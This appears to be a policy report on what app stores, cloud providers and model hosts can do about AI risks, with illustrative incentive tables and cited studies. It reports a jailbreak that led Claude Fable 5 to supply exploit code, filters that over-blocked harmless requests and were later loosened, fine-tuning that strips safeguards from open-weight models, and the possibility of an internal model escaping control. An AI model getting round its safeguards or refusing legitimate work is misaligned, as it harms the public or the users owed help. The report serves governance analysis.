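The result also depends on how much the requirement saves. If it saved 1.1 instead of 2, the store could lose only 1% of its AI business before the requirement stopped being profitable. If it saved less than 1, the store would lose money even if nobody left. Real savings may well be that small, since Section 230 may protect American stores from many claims and the fines for carrying undressing apps could be trivial. Apple and Google probably test AI apps so little because failing to test costs them little, not because they fear losing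 customers to each other.

### How the platform's own assistant changes the sum

Now suppose the platform also has its own assistant, worth 30 a year to it. If the safety requirement applies to that assistant too, it may delay new features or make the assistant refuse more requests. The platform then loses a share *d* of the 30 as users move to less restricted assistants. If 2% of the store's AI business moves, the platform still gains 0.8 from the store, but losing 2.7% of the assistant's value cancels that gain.

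If the requirement applies only to other companies' assistants, the platform's own assistant gains users instead. Suppose those users are worth 1 a year. The table compares the three cases, again using invented figures and assuming that 2% of the store's AI business moves elsewhere.

| Case | Result from the store | Effect on own assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant of its own | +0.8 | None | +0.8 |
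| Same rule for its own assistant, which loses 5% of its value | +0.8 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Rule for rivals only | +0.8 | +1 | +1.8 |

If the safety rule applied only to rivals, the platform could lose almost 20% of its store's AI business before the rule became unprofitable. It could profit even from a poor test that saved only as much as it cost, because it would take users from rivals. Courts and regulators are therefore right to look closely at a safety rule that exempts the company's own product.

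The assistant's losses are likely to be larger than the store's because people can change assistants much more easily than phones. An Android user can install ChatGPT in a minute and keep their phone, photographs and contacts. If Google made Gemini more cautious than ChatGPT, or released a new version three months late to finish testing it, some users would switch. The pressure to race comes mainly from this competition between assistants, so a store with no AI of its own would face much less pressure.

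Google probably has the strongest incentive to race, because chatbots also threaten its search business. Apple is under less pressure because it makes most of its money from phones, and its sales held up through a long period with a weak assistant. It also earns commissions from ChatGPT, which it would lose by driving ChatGPT out. Microsoft has a strong reason to protect Copilot but little power to impose a rule on rivals.

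Competition law makes a platform's safety rules fairer but can also make the platform less willing to adopt them. If Google must hold Gemini to the same standard as its rivals, it cannot profit by excluding them, and it may lose users by making Gemini more cautious. A legal standard for every assistant would reduce that risk, because users who disliked the safer Gemini could not switch to a major competitor that did not meet the standard.

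## AI risks a distribution platform can and cannot reach

Even a platform that applied the same safety rule to its own assistant and its rivals' would need a way to tell whether an AI app follows it. Much of what makes a chatbot safe or dangerous is on the developer's servers, and some AI risks do not involve an app at all.

### What a reviewer can observe

A reviewer can see who the developer is, which permissions the app requests, what data the developer says the app collects and how the app behaves in a short trial. Permissions are the most reliable of these. The reviewer can trace declared data flows only as far as the developer's server.

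An outsider can still learn a lot by using an app patiently. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) recorded its researchers using five popular companion apps, labelled what the recordings showed, and reviewed the apps' terms of use and privacy policies. It found erotic content, game-like rewards and dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. An app store could do the same for its best-selling companion apps, but it would need more than 13 minutes for each.

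Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A reviewer who holds 20 conversations has a 0.2% chance of seeing one, and would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If people have ten million conversations a day with the chatbot, about 1,000 of them will include a dangerous answer.

Testers can improve these odds by concentrating on the conversations most likely to go wrong. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) does this by dividing a user's crisis into five stages, including the move from suicidal thoughts to planning. It found no earlier benchmark that tested companion apps and general-purpose models under identical conditions, so until recently a store that wanted to compare chatbots on this risk had no ready-made test.

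Some of a model's abilities take an expert to find. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It made the model identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, supply code to exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). An app reviewer would probably not think of the technique or recognise working attack code.

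Fable 5 also shows how much a model can change after review. Anthropic released it on 9 June with filters that passed questions on risky topics to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Within days, US export controls prompted by Amazon's report forced the company to suspend the model worldwide. It returned on 1 July with a new filter. By Anthropic's account, this filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. In August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they had stopped too many legitimate questions (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

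These were all server-side changes. By August, a store's June review would have been out of date, because the model had become stricter about hacking and more permissive about biology.

### Google Play's policy on AI-generated content

Google announced Google Play's first separate policy for generative AI in October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023). The current version, Google's *AI-Generated Content*, mainly requires developers to prevent their apps from generating content that Google Play prohibits and to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Google (2024) warned developers that it could reject or remove apps that do not comply.

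The violations Google lists in its explanation of the policy include sexual deepfakes, encouragement of self-harm, voice recordings of real people that help scammers, and malicious code. The policy covers chatbots and image generators, but not apps that only summarise documents or productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as suggested email drafts. Google Play's other rules still apply to those apps.

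A reviewer can check for a reporting button in seconds, but checking whether the app prevents prohibited content is much harder. Google leaves most of that testing to developers. Its *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* recommends that they test their apps and use safeguards such as filters, and links to published testing guides, but does not require an outside evaluation. Users' reports go to the developer, so Google may never learn that hundreds of people have flagged the same chatbot.

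No independent study appears to have measured how well apps comply with the whole policy. The Tech Transparency Project's tests covered only undressing apps, one of the prohibited categories.

App store reviews are another possible source of evidence. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (AlMulla, Assi and Hassan, 2025) analysed 1,035,342 Google Play reviews of 171 generative AI apps. A language model sorted the reviews by topic and was right 91% of the time when checked against reviews the researchers had assessed by hand.

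Their results suggest that reviews are a poor way to detect harm to users. Of the reviews they sampled about emotional connection with an AI, 95% were positive, and only 6% raised concerns such as addiction or isolation. Someone who is becoming dependent on a companion chatbot may well give it five stars. Developers replied to 55% of these reviews in 2022 but to under 2% after 2024.

Customers also complain more often that filters are too strict than that they are too loose. Among reviews that mentioned content filters, 77% expressed frustration. The most common complaint, in 29%, was that a filter had blocked something harmless, while 6% said that filters let inappropriate content through. A developer who reads only these reviews would conclude that loosening the filters is good business, but the victims of undressing apps are mostly missing from them.

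AlMulla and colleagues propose that app stores award a certification badge to AI apps that meet regulatory standards, including safeguards against over-reliance, addiction and inappropriate content. They consider certification or audits especially important for apps used in education, for wellbeing or by young people. A badge would give developers a commercial reason to keep safeguards that some customers dislike. The study did not test the idea, though, and a badge's value would depend on the quality of the standard, which is much harder to define for addiction safeguards than for a working report button.

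### Five risks and the ways around a store

Platforms have several tools against harm to the user, such as when a chatbot deepens a teenager's depression. They can require an accurate age rating, ask a parent for approval, send the developer an age signal or remove the app. The teenager can get around most of these by opening the chatbot's website. AI companies rarely publish how their users divide between apps and websites, so it is hard to say how many people would do that. AlMulla and colleagues cite a 112% rise in downloads of chatbot apps in 2024, which shows that apps matter but not their share of use. Removing an app probably works better on curious users than on those attached to a particular companion.

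*Playing Games with My Heart* points out that people also use ChatGPT for companionship, so a store that tests only apps advertised as companions would miss many of the conversations where this harm could occur.

When an app harms other people, a store can remove it, refuse its advertisements and stop processing its payments. But someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate can still get one from a website or by running an open-weight image model at home. Developers can also use another company's model in their own apps through its developer interface, as the maker of a photo editor did with Grok. If a store removes the editor, other developers can still use the model. Voice scams are even further beyond the store's reach, because the scammer can make the recording on a laptop and play it over the phone to a victim who hasn't installed any app.

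Removing these apps is still worthwhile because many people who misuse them would probably not bother to set up an image model themselves, though removal does less to stop determined abusers.

Platforms have the most direct control over AI agents that act on a phone. The operating system can stop an agent from opening the banking app, whatever instructions the agent has received or been tricked into following. Google's planned certification of assistants in Europe relies on this power. But if a user connects her email account to an agent that runs on a developer's servers, the agent can read and send her messages without any permission from Android or iOS.

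Capable agents can already run on desktop computers too, where platforms have less control. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Microsoft and Apple could restrict what agents may do on Windows and macOS, but this would also restrict much ordinary software.

The developer holds most of the important controls against biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic vets them before granting access. By default, it keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

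An app store could add little to this. It has no particular knowledge of whether a laboratory has a good reason to study a virus. If it removed the Claude app, an attacker could still use the website, Anthropic's developer interface or a cloud service. The export controls of June 2026 cut off access far more effectively because they applied to Anthropic itself, which then suspended the model everywhere. Even controls on the developer would fail for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, because the developer cannot switch off their copies.

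Finally, a model that only its developer's staff use does not pass through a store, browser or messaging service. It could still escape its developer's control or help an employee cause harm. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research concluding that the EU's AI Act applies to such internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical duties are undeveloped.

A store could try to influence a developer's internal models by threatening to remove its public app. This would penalise the app's users over something the store cannot observe. It would also invite the objection in *Hilti* that a dominant company had made itself the regulator.

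### Google's identity checks outside its own store

Google is now extending its developer verification programme to apps it does not distribute, so developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps even if they use another store or their own website. The checks apply to certified Android devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

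The final programme is milder than the first plan. Google (2025) said that from September 2026 every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would have to come from a verified developer. The checks that began there on 30 September covered seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. People could still sideload unregistered apps with a developer's tool or through an "advanced flow", a series of extra steps designed to resist scams (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). The steps include a 24-hour wait, Simons (2026) reports in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*.

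Google will start extending its developer verification checks to the rest of the world in January 2027 and will widen them over several months to every source of apps. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing a government ID.

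These checks could make bans last longer. If Google expels the maker of an undressing app, he can no longer offer the app from his own website to anyone willing to tap through a warning. He would have to find someone else to register it or persuade customers to wait a day, and many impulsive customers would not wait.

Verification identifies an app's developer but doesn't show what the app does. The undressing apps that researchers found on Google Play came from developers whom Google had already admitted to its store. Verification also has no effect on websites or on open-weight models that people run themselves. It is most useful once somebody else has established that an app is harmful.

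### What a store could require of a large developer

App stores could ask more of the companies behind the most popular AI apps without testing every model themselves. The following five requirements come from an analysis of what a store could realistically check, and might apply to AI apps with more than a million monthly users. Neither Apple nor Google seems to impose all five.

1. **A named model.** The developer would state which model answers users, who made it and which safeguards are switched on. The model's name alone is not enough, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. This would also have alerted a reviewer that the photo editor depended on Grok. A developer could lie, but the store could then act on the lie without having to prove that the model was dangerous.
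2. **A published safety policy.** It would say what the app should refuse, how it treats minors and what the developer does when a safeguard fails. A reviewer can confirm in minutes that the policy exists. Its main value would come later, when outsiders could compare the developer's conduct with its promises, as browser makers did with Entrust.
3. **An outside evaluation.** The developer would submit a recent report that names the evaluator, the version tested and the risks covered. Some public bodies can already do this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's new safeguards before the model returned. A small developer could rely partly on the evaluation of the model it uses, but would have to test its own changes. As with audits of certificate authorities, a good report would not prove that the product is safe.
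4. **An incident contact.** A named team would have to answer the store within a day about a serious report. The developer could also tell the store how many reports it receives through the button that Google Play requires, so that a sudden rise would be visible to someone else.
5. **Notice of major changes.** The developer would tell the store when it replaced the model or substantially loosened a safeguard. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology blocks would count, while a routine adjustment to a filter would not. The store should ask for notice and not prior approval, because waiting for approval could delay an urgent repair.

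The fourth and fifth requirements depend on agreement about what counts as serious. After Amazon's report, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft framework for judging the severity of jailbreaks. Stores could adapt such a scale, but they would need a different one for emotional harm, which often comes from a long relationship rather than a single answer.

This list would mostly produce documents, which can be false or out of date. As with Apple's rule against hidden functions, the store would have to discover a deception before punishing it. Still, a large developer has more to lose from a false statement than an operator who can easily open a new account. Apple and Google would also have to apply the list to Siri and Gemini.

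### Cloud providers and model hosts

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are better placed than app stores to deal with some of these risks. The most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run, and few companies own enough of them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers help enforce AI rules by securing models against theft, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers do and cutting off those who break the rules.

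A cloud provider knows whom it bills and how much computing each customer uses. With some work, it could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one. It cannot currently tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. It could therefore help enforce a rule that developers must report large training runs, but it could not easily tell whether the resulting chatbot is safe for children.

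The proposal to regulate AI through cloud providers reaches models that never leave the laboratory, which an app store cannot do. But some leading developers own their data centres, so they may be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use too, which would require a government to supervise the provider. They also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight. The United States had begun to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers under Executive Order 14110, but has since revoked the order.

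Amazon's part in the Fable 5 case gives limited support to the idea. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, and its researchers found a weakness that led to government action. But they found it by testing the model, not by monitoring customers' use of computing power, and the government forced the suspension, not Amazon.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines model hosts, the websites where developers share AI models, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. It opens with a 2022 case in which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

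Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive suggested keeping the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people use it with a click. Staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the same model could help researchers detect hate speech. Gorwa and Veale consider models harder to moderate than videos or posts because a host has to judge what people might do with them. Hosts can take measures short of deletion, such as restricting who may download a model or attaching conditions to its licence.

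| | App store | Cloud provider | Model host |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | The app, its permissions and sample answers | The customer and its use of computing power | The model's files and description |
| What it can stop | New downloads and updates | Training or services on its own machines | New downloads of a model |
| Main way round it | The developer's website | Another provider or a private data centre | Copies already downloaded, or another host |
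| Risk it suits best | Harmful consumer apps | Large training runs and AI services | Models built or adapted for abuse |

Ansari's more recent assessment covers 20 ways of controlling models while people use them, including controls that cloud providers and model hosts could apply. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill, and none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, although a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

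Open-weight models are the hardest case for all these companies. Ansari notes that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can remove the safeguards inside a model. A cloud provider can still refuse to run the altered model, and a host can refuse to list it. But if the model is small enough for a home computer, the computer's owner can run it without either company.
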